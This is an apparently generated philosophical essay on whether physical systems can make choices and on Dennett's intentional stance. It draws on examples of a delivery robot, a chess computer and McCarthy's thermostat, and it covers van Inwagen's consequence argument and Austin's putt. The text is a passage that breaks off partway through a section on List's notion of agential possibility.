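# Choice as a model of physical systems, and the intentional stance towards machines

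## What would it mean for physics to contain choice?

A choice model describes a system by the options open to it, its beliefs about where each option leads, its goals, and a rule for selecting an option. Economists model shoppers this way, biologists model foraging birds this way, and engineers write route planners that closely fit the pattern. The laws of physics instead relate the state of a system at one time to its states at other times, sometimes with certainty and sometimes with a probability, and no term in them stands for an option, a belief or a goal. Yet shoppers, birds and route planners are all physical systems, and how the two descriptions of them relate is an old philosophical problem. It now matters in practice because people routinely predict machines by treating them as rational agents, a strategy the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance.

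### States, laws and chance

The state of a system is everything about it at a given moment that affects what happens next. For a ball in flight, ignoring air resistance, the height *h* and upward velocity *v* are enough. A dynamical law gives the later states from the current one. After *t* seconds, for example, the ball's height is *h* + *vt* − ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Determinism applies this idea to the whole world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a world is deterministic if it has a well-defined state at every time, and that state together with the true laws of nature logically entails all later states.

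A system can be deterministic under this definition even if nobody can predict what it will do. An idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle is deterministic, but each bounce off the obstacle magnifies tiny differences in the ball's starting direction. Two nearly identical shots soon follow very different paths, which makes the table unpredictable for any finite observer.

A stochastic law gives probabilities for different outcomes instead of determining a single one, as a deterministic law does. For example, an atom of radium-226 has a 50% chance of decaying within about 1,600 years, and on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, no further information about the atom would let anyone predict when it will decay.

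Quantum mechanics has not settled whether the fundamental laws of physics are deterministic. Its central equation, Schrödinger's, is deterministic. Chance enters if one adds, as textbooks long did, that a measurement makes the system jump to one of several outcomes. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm built a version without jumps, in which particles follow definite paths and the statistics are the same. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) argues that strict determinism must be false at the classical level as well as the quantum one, because it rests on mathematical idealisations that do not seem to hold in physical reality. "Must" looks too strong while deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics remain viable, although nobody has yet extended Bohm's to all of modern particle physics.

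Observation may never settle whether a system is deterministic. In *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, David Nolland works through the Bernoulli map, a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. An observer who records only a 0 for numbers below one half and a 1 otherwise would write 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The rule is deterministic, but if the starting number is drawn uniformly from the interval, the record has exactly the statistics of fair coin tosses. Someone who sees only the record can therefore model it as either deterministic or random.

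Deterministic and probabilistic laws both leave out an agent's reasons for choosing. Rovelli (2020) observes in *Agency in Physics* that physical laws have the form "whenever A, then B" or "whenever A, then B with such a probability", where A and B are physical conditions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ted leaves a televised football match to fetch a beer because he is a little thirsty and enjoyed doing the same on other Saturdays. A deterministic physics would derive his trip from the state of the world in 1900, but only by deriving the entire physical state of that later afternoon, including the fridge. That state would include his thirst as an arrangement of particles, but nothing in the derivation would identify it as a reason.

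A law that allows more than one future does not by itself give a system options. The philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape, for which Newton's equations have many solutions. The ball can stay at the top forever, or it can start to slide at any moment and in any direction. (Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system.) The ball has many possible futures, but it has no goals and no beliefs about any of them.

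### The dilemma

Determinism and chance both make it hard to see how an act could be free. If earlier states and the laws fixed what somebody did, it seems that nothing else could have happened. If the act was random instead, it seems that nobody controlled it, not even the person who did it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer gave a classic statement of this problem, as it affects moral responsibility, in "Freedom and Necessity", a 1954 essay that appears in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). If it is an accident that a man chose as he did, blaming him is irrational. If it is no accident, there is presumably a causal explanation, which leads back to determinism. Saying that the choice came from the man's character raises the same problem again, since one can ask whether he came by that character by accident.

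Hossenfelder (2012), in *The Free Will Function*, reaches the same conclusion from physics. Nobody can predict when the atoms in a radioactive block will decay, but that doesn't lead anyone to think the block has free will. She finds no candidate for a fundamental theory that is neither deterministic nor random, and combining determinism with randomness does not produce a third alternative.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Whether anything else could have happened depends on what one holds fixed, and most of the argument over alternatives is about what that should be. The other half of the dilemma mixes two meanings of chance, since an event may lack a determining cause or may lack anyone in control of it. Inferring the second from the first requires a further premise, which people who find the dilemma compelling often leave unstated. Ayer himself concluded that the opposite of freedom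 is constraint, and that a caused act can be free.

### A robot at a fork

A delivery robot reaches a fork in a path. Its program estimates 40 seconds to the destination by the left path and 55 by the right, and the robot goes left.

One way to describe the episode is as a table of state transitions, in which each line pairs a state with its successor. A few lines might look like this:

| State at one step | State at the next step |
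|---|---|
| At the fork, wheels stopped; left estimate 40, right estimate 55; no direction stored | The same, with "left" stored as the direction |
| At the fork, wheels stopped; "left" stored | Wheels turning left |
| At the fork, wheels stopped; left estimate 70, right estimate 55; no direction stored | The same, with "right" stored as the direction |

On this occasion the robot passes through the first two lines. The third covers a case that did not arise.

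The other description is a choice model. The options are the left path and the right path, and the beliefs are that the left takes 40 seconds and the right takes 55. The goal is to arrive soon, and the selection rule is to take the path with the smaller estimate. Decision theorists would write the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that the modelled agent tries to maximise. If utility is minus the travel time in seconds, the left path scores −40 and the right −55, so the robot goes left.

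Most explanations of human conduct have this shape. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says they assume that someone has several options, evaluates them in light of a goal, and picks one on that basis. He defines the mental terms thinly, with a belief as a representation of what things are like and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of such states. On these definitions, a number in the robot's memory can count as a belief about the left path, whether or not the robot feels or understands anything.

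List describes a chess computer in the same two ways: as considering the legal moves and picking the one that scores best on its objective function, and as a mechanism that takes each position to a unique next position. Because the second description works just as well, he declines to credit the computer with free will, and by that standard the robot would not qualify either. But he adds that if the mechanism can only be specified by referring to the objective function, we have not really eliminated the choice model. Something like this happens with the robot. If each estimate is a whole number of seconds from 1 to 600, the table needs a line for each of 360,000 pairs, and anyone filling it in would do so by applying "the smaller estimate wins", plus some convention for ties.

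The dilemma also applies to the robot. With 40 and 55 in its memory, the program would never send it to the right. An engineer could add a random number generator that overrides the comparison one time in ten. The robot would then sometimes go right, but its estimates would not affect where it went on those occasions.

### Could a basic law contain choice?

Hossenfelder tried to write down what such a law might look like. She imagines a history that is predictable except at certain moments, when an agent faces ten alternatives numbered 0 to 9. At each of these moments, a "free will function" returns one digit. One can build such a function from a number whose decimals never end or repeat, by reading its digits backwards from a fixed place very far along. In a small example using π, starting just before the tenth decimal, the function would return 3, 5, 6, 2 and so on. Nobody can work out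 the next choice from a record of past ones, yet none of the choices is random, since the function specifies every one. Hossenfelder admits that the example is arbitrary and does not describe the actual world, but it is meant to show that "neither deterministic nor random" is a coherent specification.

It probably is, but the free will function has no place for what an agent believes or wants. It supplies only options and a selection. An agent run by the function takes alternative 6 because 6 is the next digit, whereas the robot goes left because 40 is less than 55. So a physics that escaped the dilemma could still lack choice, which suggests that determinism and chance are not the whole problem.

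Rovelli starts from existing physics and finds agency in how people describe it. Physicists often write as though an outside agent acted on a system, as in "if you compress a gas, it heats up." The agent could be a hand on a piston or wind pushing air down a mountainside. Either counts as an agent because the description of the gas starts with the compression and ignores whatever came before. In the more interesting case, the agent's internal workings are too complex to reconstruct, so an observer who tracks only large-scale variables sees one past and *N* possible futures. Learning which future came about yields log₂ *N* bits of information, and Rovelli argues that this information requires a rise in entropy. His simple model of a system that chooses is a hot body that occasionally touches a cold one made of *N* parts, with each contact warming one part above the rest.

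A warm body's behavior meets at most half of the four-part definition of choice, since warm bodies have no beliefs or goals. Rovelli allows that a real agent may compute possible futures using memory and values, but holds that this makes no difference to physics, because in every case the describer has disregarded some physical links. That may well be right about physics, but it does not explain why the robot's estimates are worth mentioning and the hot body's molecules are not.

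*Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (2021) takes the dissenting view that agency already exists in the world but is hidden by the equations, where it appears as deterministic motion or quantum randomness. It argues that the laws permit agency, and that without agency the way actions feel could not guide an organism's behaviour. But if the equations fit the behaviour with or without agency, no measurement of that behaviour can be evidence for agency, so the argument has to rest on the premise about feelings.

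### Fundamental, useful or real

The claim that physics contains choice can mean three things, which are easily confused. It can mean that choice is fundamental, so that a complete list of basic laws would have to mention it. It can mean that choice is a useful concept, one that helps people predict, explain or build things. Or it can mean that choice is real at a higher level, so that "the robot chose the left path" describes a genuine feature of the world even though no basic law contains the word "chose". If choice is not fundamental, it could still be useful or real at a higher level. Nor does being useful make a concept real. Navigators find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere around the Earth, although no such sphere exists.

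Temperature is the standard example of a concept that is absent from the basic laws of physics but indispensable in practice. A single molecule has a speed but no temperature. The micro-state of a gas lists the position and velocity of every molecule. Temperature belongs to the macro-state, a coarser description shared by an enormous number of micro-states, and we rely on it to predict when a kettle will boil. Physicists also know that the concept stops working well for small numbers of particles, because the fluctuations become too large. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) gives their size as 1/√*N* for *N* particles, which is ten per cent for 100 particles and less than one part in a hundred billion for a litre of air.

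Like temperature, choice can be absent from the basic laws without that being an objection to it, but the analogy may not go further. Temperature has an agreed physical definition. In a simple gas it is proportional to the molecules' average kinetic energy, and more generally its inverse is the rate at which entropy rises with energy. Two physicists with the same data will therefore compute the same temperature. There is no agreed formula for working out the options, beliefs and goals of a circuit board or a brain from its microstate. Even the robot's left turn onto the shorter route is consistent with two goals, arriving soon and saving battery. Temperature also becomes less useful as a description when the number of particles *N* is small, because relative fluctuations scale as 1/√*N*, and there is no similar measure of when describing a system in terms of choice stops being useful.

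Philosophers have three main views on whether choices are real. Eliminativists would drop choice from any serious account of the world because they think there is only a physical system evolving under its laws. List replies that economics, history and the law would then have to explain people the way physicists explain planets and the diffusion of heat. A second group treats choice as a convenient fiction, holding that the robot behaves as if it chose and that there is no further fact about whether it did. Realists hold that choices exist at the level of agents much as temperatures exist at the level of gases. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020) defends the general form of this view, that successful higher-level theories capture real causal processes and are more than useful descriptions. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) extends it to beliefs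 and desires. List defends realism by arguing that success in explaining a system as an agent is evidence that it is one, especially when no other explanation works, just as the success of explanations by gravity is evidence of gravity.

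## What is the intentional stance, and how does it treat simple machines?

Which systems a choice model suits is a separate question from whether choices are real. Dennett proposes to answer it by prediction. We take the intentional stance towards a system, work out what a rational agent in its place would do, and see whether the system does it. "Intentional" is a technical term here, meaning "about something" rather than "on purpose". Dennett and Haugeland explain in *Intentionality* (1987) that this aboutness is a property that a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks.

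Dennett introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a chess computer, and also applied it to people and animals. In *True Believers* (1981), an essay that became a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he extended it to clams and thermostats. Both texts compare the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting a system's behavior.

### Physics, design and rationality

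The physical stance predicts a system's behavior from its physical makeup, its current condition and the laws of physics. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Because the physical stance assumes nothing about what the system is for, it applies to broken systems as well as working ones. Dennett calls it a dogma of the physical sciences that, quantum indeterminacy aside, this strategy always works in principle. In practice, it often requires more information and calculation than anyone can manage.

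The design stance takes less work than predicting from physics, because it assumes that a system will do what it was designed to do. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The predictor can also choose a level of detail. Dennett notes that one engineer might divide a chess computer into parts that generate strategies and parts that test their consequences, while another might divide it into transistors and switches. The stance also works for hearts and kidneys, since evolution gave them functions. It fails when a system breaks down or leaves the conditions it was made for, as an alarm clock would if it were filled with liquid helium, and the predictor then has to go back to physics.

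A predictor who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system works as designed and also that the design is good, so that the system will do whatever best serves its goals given the information it has. The second assumption lets the predictor ignore the design, but it also adds a way for the prediction to fail, because a machine that works as designed may have a bad design.

### The steps of an intentional prediction

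A mouse can see a cat at the hole on its left and some cheese at the hole on its right. Almost anyone would predict that the mouse goes right, including people who know nothing about how mice behave in mazes. The example comes from the 1971 paper, and *True Believers* spells out the procedure behind predictions of this kind:

1. Decide to treat the mouse as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
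3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that.

The predictor attributes the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. The mouse therefore gets a belief about the cat, but none about the number of floorboards. A false belief needs a special explanation of how it arose, and that explanation usually consists mostly of true beliefs. A man may believe that there is a snake on the barstool because he believes, truly, that he seems to see one and that he is sitting a yard away from it. For desires, the predictor starts with basics such as survival, food and the absence of pain, and an odd or self-destructive desire also needs a special explanation.

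The last step also requires some logic. The mouse believes that there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat there, it had better not go left. We can't predict its behaviour from these beliefs unless we assume it can combine them. Dennett concludes that anyone who attributes beliefs to a system must also assume that it draws the obvious inferences from them. Otherwise they could never rule out that it will do something utterly stupid.

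The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards, because real agents fall short of it. When a person does something unexpected, we tend to think first that he didn't hear, or that he wants something else, and only later that he is irrational. If the exceptions continue, we may stop looking for his reasons and learn his patterns of response instead, which Dennett counts as a return to the design stance. But a predictor who can always invent another belief to explain away a failed prediction will never find out that the stance is failing.

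### One chess position, three predictions

Suppose a computer is playing Black. It has a king on g8 and pawns on e6, f7, g7 and h7 (the letters name columns of the board and the numbers name rows). White has a king on g1 and pawns on e3, f2, g2 and h2. White's queen has just captured Black's queen on d5. The black pawn on e6 can capture the white queen in return. Black has nine other legal moves, and all of them leave White a queen ahead.

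The human opponent can use the intentional stance to predict the computer's reply in about a second. The opponent treats the computer as a rational player whose goal is to win and who has the information that a white queen stands on d5, where a pawn can take it. Such a player takes the queen. The opponent needs to know the rules of chess, but nothing about the program.

From the design stance, one predicts the move by following the program. A very simple program might look one move ahead, add up the value of its own pieces, subtract the value of White's, and play the move with the highest result. If a queen counts 9 and a pawn 1, taking the queen leaves four pawns on each side, for a score of 0. Any other move leaves Black with 4 points against White's 13, for a score of −9, so the program takes the queen. A serious chess program looks much further ahead, so following it by hand would take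 far longer, but the method is the same.

To predict the machine's reply from the physical stance, someone would start from its electrical state and trace the effects of White's move through the circuits. Dennett says this would work in principle but calls it "a pointless and herculean labor." Sometimes, though, the physical stance is the easiest of the three to use. Anyone who notices that the computer is unplugged can predict that it won't reply.

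All three methods predict the same move in this position, but a small mistake can make their predictions differ. Suppose the programmer typed 0 instead of 9 for the value of a queen. All ten moves then score 0, and the program plays whichever comes first in its list, perhaps moving the king to f8. Someone who has read the program will predict this correctly, while the human opponent will still expect the pawn to take the queen. If a memory chip has failed, even the person who has read the program may be wrong. Dennett therefore holds that the intentional stance works best for an opponent, the design stance for someone redesigning the machine, and the physical stance for someone repairing it.

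Most chess positions are less clear-cut, and Dennett admits that intentional predictions can be unreliable. The predictor may not know what information the machine has. The machine's goals may not single out one best move, or the predictor may be too weak a player to find it. Ten years later he added that the stance is useful even then, because it narrows the many legal moves in a typical position to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. The predictor's weakness is a bigger problem now than in 1971, because chess programs now beat every human player. An amateur playing against one will often fail to guess its next move, but can still predict that it will win and that it won't give away its queen for nothing.

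Dennett also claimed in 1971 that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which left the intentional stance as the only manageable way to predict their moves. This is true for a person working with pencil and paper. But anyone with a copy of the program and a second computer can run the copy on the same position, with the same settings, and read off the move. This prediction is from the design stance, since it relies on the program and assumes nothing about whether the program plays well. The opponent at the board didn't have a copy, so they needed the intentional stance.

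### The lectern

If successful prediction is the test, everything may seem to pass. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines treating the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put.

The prediction is correct but tells us nothing new, because we already knew that the lectern would stay where it was and chose its belief and desire to give that result. We could equally have said that it wants to travel but believes the floor outside is unsafe. With the mouse, we work out its beliefs from what it can see and its desires from what mice need, before we know which way it will go.

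The lectern example shows that accurate predictions are not enough. The stance must also give us predictions that we didn't already have, based on beliefs and desires that we had some independent reason to attribute. This requirement easily excludes the lectern, but it is harder to decide whether it excludes a thermostat.

### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who invented the term "artificial intelligence", thought that thermostats have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) says that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair it. He considers ascribing beliefs to a thermostat legitimate but not much use, because engineers understand thermostats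 perfectly well without doing so. He chose the example because it is so simple, and partly to provoke people who regarded ascribing beliefs to machines as sloppy.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the temperature on the dial and off when it is a degree above. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK, plus the goal that the room should be OK. He then checks this list against criteria for a good ascription. The beliefs should be consistent, come from observation and lead to action that serves the goal. The ascription should also be economical, with no more beliefs than the behaviour requires. A stone neither changes nor does anything, so by this last criterion it gets no beliefs, and neither would a lectern.

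The philosopher John Searle, a well-known critic of claims that computers think, found this funny. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and getting the three beliefs in reply. Searle calls this his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for computers. But McCarthy claimed less than Searle's joke suggests. He says we need not credit the thermostat with understanding the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. He also doesn't credit it with an opinion about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on.

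McCarthy's home heating system provides a better argument than the thermostat alone. The upstairs was too hot, and it was natural to guess that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both guesses were wrong. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck. Talking about beliefs helped to sort the possible faults into false information and failed action, but a plumber still had to use the physical stance to find the stuck valve. McCarthy would also say that a thermostat with its wires cut still knows whether the room is too cold, since a repairer then knows to check the wires rather than the sensor.

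McCarthy's case is stronger still for complicated programs. In the 1970s many people often shared one large computer, with a program that allotted time to each of them. When it refused to run a job, the user might guess that it believed he had just had a turn or had used up his quota. McCarthy notes that people can often test such guesses while knowing surprisingly little about how the program works. A sceptic could replace "it believes that the quota is used up" with "the number stored for the quota is zero". McCarthy allows for this when he says that a brief description of a machine's state may require mental qualities "or qualities isomorphic to them", meaning qualities with the same structure under another name. Dennett similarly said in 1971 that the predictions are the same whether we speak of a computer's beliefs or of "belief-analogues".

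McCarthy also explains why running a copy of the program may not replace ascribing goals and beliefs to it. Even someone with a complete listing may be unable to observe the program's current state, or may lack a usable description of its surroundings. The simulation may run a billion times too slowly. And no finite number of simulations can establish a general statement about what the program does, whereas an ascription of goals and beliefs may yield one. These limits on what people can find out are good reasons for a programmer to use the intentional stance, but they don't settle whether the program has beliefs in any further sense.

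### How much prediction is enough?

Dennett's standard for calling something an intentional system changed over the years. In 1971, a system qualified if ascribing beliefs and desires to it could predict its behaviour "at least sometimes". In an early passage quoted by the philosopher Stephen Stich in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), some computers qualify because the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them. *True Believers* requires that the predictions be reliable and "voluminous". List uses a later standard from Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), which counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance as an intentional system.

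A thermostat passes the 1971 test but fails a test of efficiency, since an engineer can predict its behavior at least as easily from its design. The later tests are harder to apply because "voluminously" has no numerical threshold. The intentional stance yields several predictions about a thermostat, but after half a dozen there is not much left to predict. Two such predictions are that the heat will come on if someone opens a window in January, and that it will stay off if someone holds a candle under the sensor, because the thermostat will falsely "believe" that the room is warm.

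Dennett counts the thermostat as a degenerate case of an intentional system, and he argues against drawing a line that would exclude it. He first grants it a few beliefs about the room and the boiler, then takes away most of their content. The same control mechanism, connected to a different sensor and switch, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. We can say only that it "believes" that some *A* is too *F*, and that it will do *K* if it wants *A* to be less *F*.

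Dennett then imagines adding to the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise people shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt. Eventually we can't imagine any other setting in which it would work. According to Dennett, we then say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in, though there was "no magic moment" at which it acquired them.

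The argument shows that the content of a machine's beliefs can grow by degrees, but not that a thermostat has much of that content. A pile of sand also grows one grain at a time, and two grains are still not a heap. Dennett partly agrees, since he says the differences of degree are so great that understanding a simple intentional system gives little basis for understanding a complex one. The sliding scale therefore offers little guidance on machines of intermediate complexity.

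### List's stricter rule

List sets a stricter standard than Dennett does, which is reasonable because he is asking about free will, and in his account free will requires options and control as well as beliefs and goals. He says we should not attribute free will to a system unless viewing it as a choice-making agent is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. The chess computer fails this test because a state-change rule, which takes each position to the next, describes it equally well. List excludes the thermostat for the same reason.

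The rule seems right about the thermostat. With the dial at 20 degrees, the thermostat's complete state-change rule is to turn the heat on below 19, turn it off above 21, and otherwise leave it as it is. We can state and apply this state-change rule without mentioning a goal.

The chess computer is different, because List allows in a footnote that choice may remain if we need the objective function (the formula that scores each move) to state the rule. How much he concedes depends on what "need" means. In principle, nobody needs the objective function, because the rule could be a table that lists every chess position next to its successor, without any scores. But there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody could actually write the table. And if the existence of such a table were enough to remove choice, no deterministic machine with finitely many states and inputs could pass List's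 test, however sophisticated it was. He can't want that, because he allows that a sufficiently complex AI system might qualify.

In practice, everyone who states the rule for the simple chess program in our example uses the objective function. The program generates the legal moves, scores the results and keeps the move with the highest score. Even if we describe these steps as arithmetic on the contents of memory and never use the word "goal", the legal moves are still the options, the stored position still functions as a belief, the scores still rank the outcomes, and keeping the highest is still the selection rule. Because the state-change rule contains every part of the choice model under another name, it is not a rival explanation that makes the model unnecessary, and List's reason for excluding the chess computer fails.

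The chess computer still has no free will under List's rule, which requires the choice model to be clearly superior. Given the footnote, the two descriptions of this program are roughly tied, because a description can't be clearly superior to a reworded copy of itself. But List can no longer contrast the two descriptions, so he can't say that the thermostat and the chess computer fail for the same reason.

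The footnote also makes the answer depend on how the machine works inside. Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to imitate the simple program, so that it goes straight from a position to a move. The network would still take the queen on d5, and the opponent would predict this as before. But it might compute the move through a long series of multiplications and additions, with no objective function that scores the alternatives. By the footnote's test, the network would then not be choosing, even though it plays the same moves as the program. The intentional stance ignores the inside of the machine, so it treats the two alike. Someone who thinks that choosing involves comparing options may prefer the footnote's answer here, and so has a reason not to rely on prediction alone.

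List says that if an AI system is so complex that non-intentional explanations are practically infeasible, then agency may be as indispensable for explaining it as it is for explaining people. But feasibility depends on who is explaining, so the choice model could be superior for one observer and not for another. For example, the programmer with a second computer can follow a program that the opponent at the board can't. Dennett considered the same difficulty for his own view and thought it would be intolerable if a thing were a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He answers that each observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work if someone adopted it is an objective fact, though this leaves open whether the beliefs themselves are real. List could give a similar answer if he measured the choice model's superiority by something other than convenience,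 and one can try to measure it numerically.

Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a standard of this sort, which he calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Bennett thinks it unlikely that any one physiological mechanism covers all those cases and excludes behaviour that has nothing to do with food. If so, "it does what it thinks will get it food" captures something that descriptions of the mechanisms miss. By this condition, we don't need to attribute beliefs or goals to a wall thermostat, because one mechanism accounts for everything it does.

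Thermostats in general are harder to classify because their mechanisms vary. Some contain a bending metal strip and others a digital sensor, but McCarthy points out that the beliefs he ascribes are the same across the whole class. That seems to satisfy Bennett's condition. But the design stance covers the class just as well, since every thermostat closes a switch when the temperature falls below a set point, whatever its mechanism. McCarthy has shown that we need some description above the level of the mechanism, but that description doesn't have to involve beliefs.

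Chess computers are harder to unite in this way. Their programs differ greatly, and about all they share at the level of design is that each is meant to win. If we know what a thermostat is for and how its dial is set, we can work out when it will switch, but we can't predict a chess computer's next move just from knowing that it is meant to win. We have to look at the board and work out what would help it to win, which is using the intentional stance.

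## Can a system that obeys physical law have more than one option?

A choice model of the robot at the fork lists two options, left and right, but the robot's program was always going to send it left. If an option is something the system can really do, the model appears to list one that doesn't exist. Economists' models of shoppers would have the same fault if the laws of physics turned out to be deterministic.

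Most philosophers treat this as a problem about free will, because it is natural to think that people act freely only if they could have done something else. But the problem may extend to all agency. List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, discusses the philosopher Helen Steward's view that determinism would rule out agency because to act is to settle something that was open until then. List gives the example of choosing coffee over tea, which settled what he would drink that morning. In a deterministic world, the state of the universe long before his birth would already have settled it.

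### The consequence argument

The best-known argument that determinism leaves nobody any alternatives comes from the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who published it in 1975 and expanded it in his book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). In his example, a judge could spare a condemned prisoner by raising his hand at a certain moment, and he keeps it down. The argument runs roughly as follows:

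1. If determinism is true, the complete state of the world at some time before the judge's birth, together with the laws of nature, logically entails that he keeps his hand down.
2. Nobody has a choice about what entails what. So nobody has a choice about whether the hand stays down *if* the world was in that state and those laws hold.
3. Nobody has a choice about the state of the world before the judge's birth.
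4. So nobody has a choice about whether the hand stays down *if* those laws hold.
5. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
6. So nobody, including the judge, has a choice about whether the hand stays down.

Van Inwagen writes N*p* for "*p* is true, and nobody has or ever had any choice about whether *p*". Steps 4 and 6 use the transfer rule that N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*) together imply N*q*. The rule seems valid. For example, if nobody has a choice about the sun burning out, or about the fact that life on Earth will end if it does, then nobody has a choice about life on Earth ending.

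In 1996, however, Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. Suppose I have a coin and never toss it. I have no choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, since tossing it would not let me pick heads. For the same reason, I have no choice about the fact that it doesn't land tails. Van Inwagen's rules then imply that I have no choice about its landing neither way. But I do have a choice about that, because I could toss it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the definition, so that N*p* now means roughly that *p* would be true whatever anybody did. The fact that the coin doesn't land heads no longer meets the definition, because if I tossed it, it might land heads. The same goes for tails. Facts about the distant past and the laws still seem to meet it, so the argument still works.

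Compatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism can both be true, can deny that the past or the laws are fixed in the sense the argument requires. David Lewis, for instance, held that if the judge had raised his hand, some law would have been broken shortly beforehand, though not by the judge. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that many philosophers find the consequences of such denials unacceptable. Other compatibilists focus instead on what it means to say the judge "could" have raised his hand.

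### If he had chosen to

G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that "he could have done otherwise" may just mean "he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to", and Ayer later gave a similar account. To apply this conditional analysis to the judge, we imagine the situation closest to the real one in which he chooses to raise his hand, and ask what happens. His arm is healthy and nobody is holding it, so the hand goes up. Determinism may guarantee that he never makes that choice, but it doesn't make the conditional false. The analysis also distinguishes this judge from a paralysed one, whose hand would stay down whatever he chose.

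But a person may be unable to choose an action, even if he would succeed in doing it if he chose to. Keith Lehrer imagined somebody who is offered a bowl of red sweets and has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, since his arm works. But he can't bring himself to choose it, and it seems wrong to say that he could have taken a sweet.

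*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) adapts a logical test from Lehrer that makes the same point. The test uses two statements about this man: he doesn't try to take a sweet, and if he doesn't try, he can't take one. Together they entail that he can't take one, but not that he would fail if he tried. So "he can" and "he would if he tried" have different meanings.

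One could add that he must also have been able to choose otherwise. But analysing this "able" in the same way gives "he would have chosen to if he had chosen to choose to", which is no help. On a newer version of the analysis, a person can do something if he is generally disposed to do it when he tries. List objects that a pianist may be disposed to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly and still freeze at an audition, with little she can do about it.

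### Austin's putt

The philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a very short putt and being sure he could have holed it. He insisted that he meant "conditions as they precisely were". Taylor and Dennett argue in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), a revision of their 2002 paper, that he can't have meant this quite literally.

Taylor and Dennett read "Austin could have holed the putt" as a claim about possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. The claim is true if Austin holes the putt in at least one world within some set *X*, so the answer depends on which worlds *X* includes. If it includes worlds where Austin has had years of lessons, the claim can be true even if he is actually a hopeless golfer. But if determinism is true and *X* includes only worlds identical to ours up to the moment of the putt, then nobody who missed a putt could have holed it.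 They see no good reason to make *X* that small.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010), a blog post, reports the paper's evidence that Austin wasn't considering only the exact conditions of his missed putt. He went on to say that further experiments might confirm that he could have holed it, and any further putt takes place in slightly different conditions, with different grass and a different breeze. If Austin holed 95 out of 100 such putts, most people would agree that he could have holed the one he missed, but those successes would be irrelevant if only the exact conditions counted.

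Taylor and Dennett also discuss chess programs. These are deterministic, but they can play a different game each time by using a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number into a long sequence of numbers that look random. If we replay a game from the same starting number, we get the same moves and learn nothing new. We begin to find out what the program can do when we change the number.

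An incompatibilist, who thinks that determinism rules out free will, will say that this changes the subject. She deliberately asked about the exact conditions, and the other putts show only that Austin is good at putting, which she never doubted. Taylor and Dennett can answer that his skill is what we care about when we decide whether to blame him for the miss or tell him to practise. I find this convincing about golf, but less so about a crime, where the accused may want to know whether he could have held back on that one occasion.

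Taylor and Dennett also claim that the consequence argument depends on an invalid rule of inference. Gustafsson (2020), in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument*, replies that their objection fails against a better and more standard version of the argument. In *Lovers of the Consequence argument*, Taylor and Dennett announce a rebuttal, which they say the journal would not consider because they could not reasonably disguise who wrote it.

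List makes a different objection, that the choice of *X* may seem ad hoc. Taylor and Dennett say that the worlds should be similar to ours, but not in which respects. List tries to supply a rule with his own theory.

### Two micro-states and one hiker

List's rule is to hold the agent's macro-state fixed and let the micro-state vary. The macro-state is the condition of the agent and her surroundings, including her beliefs and desires, as our best theory of human behaviour would describe it. List calls something agentially possible if it is possible given that macro-state.

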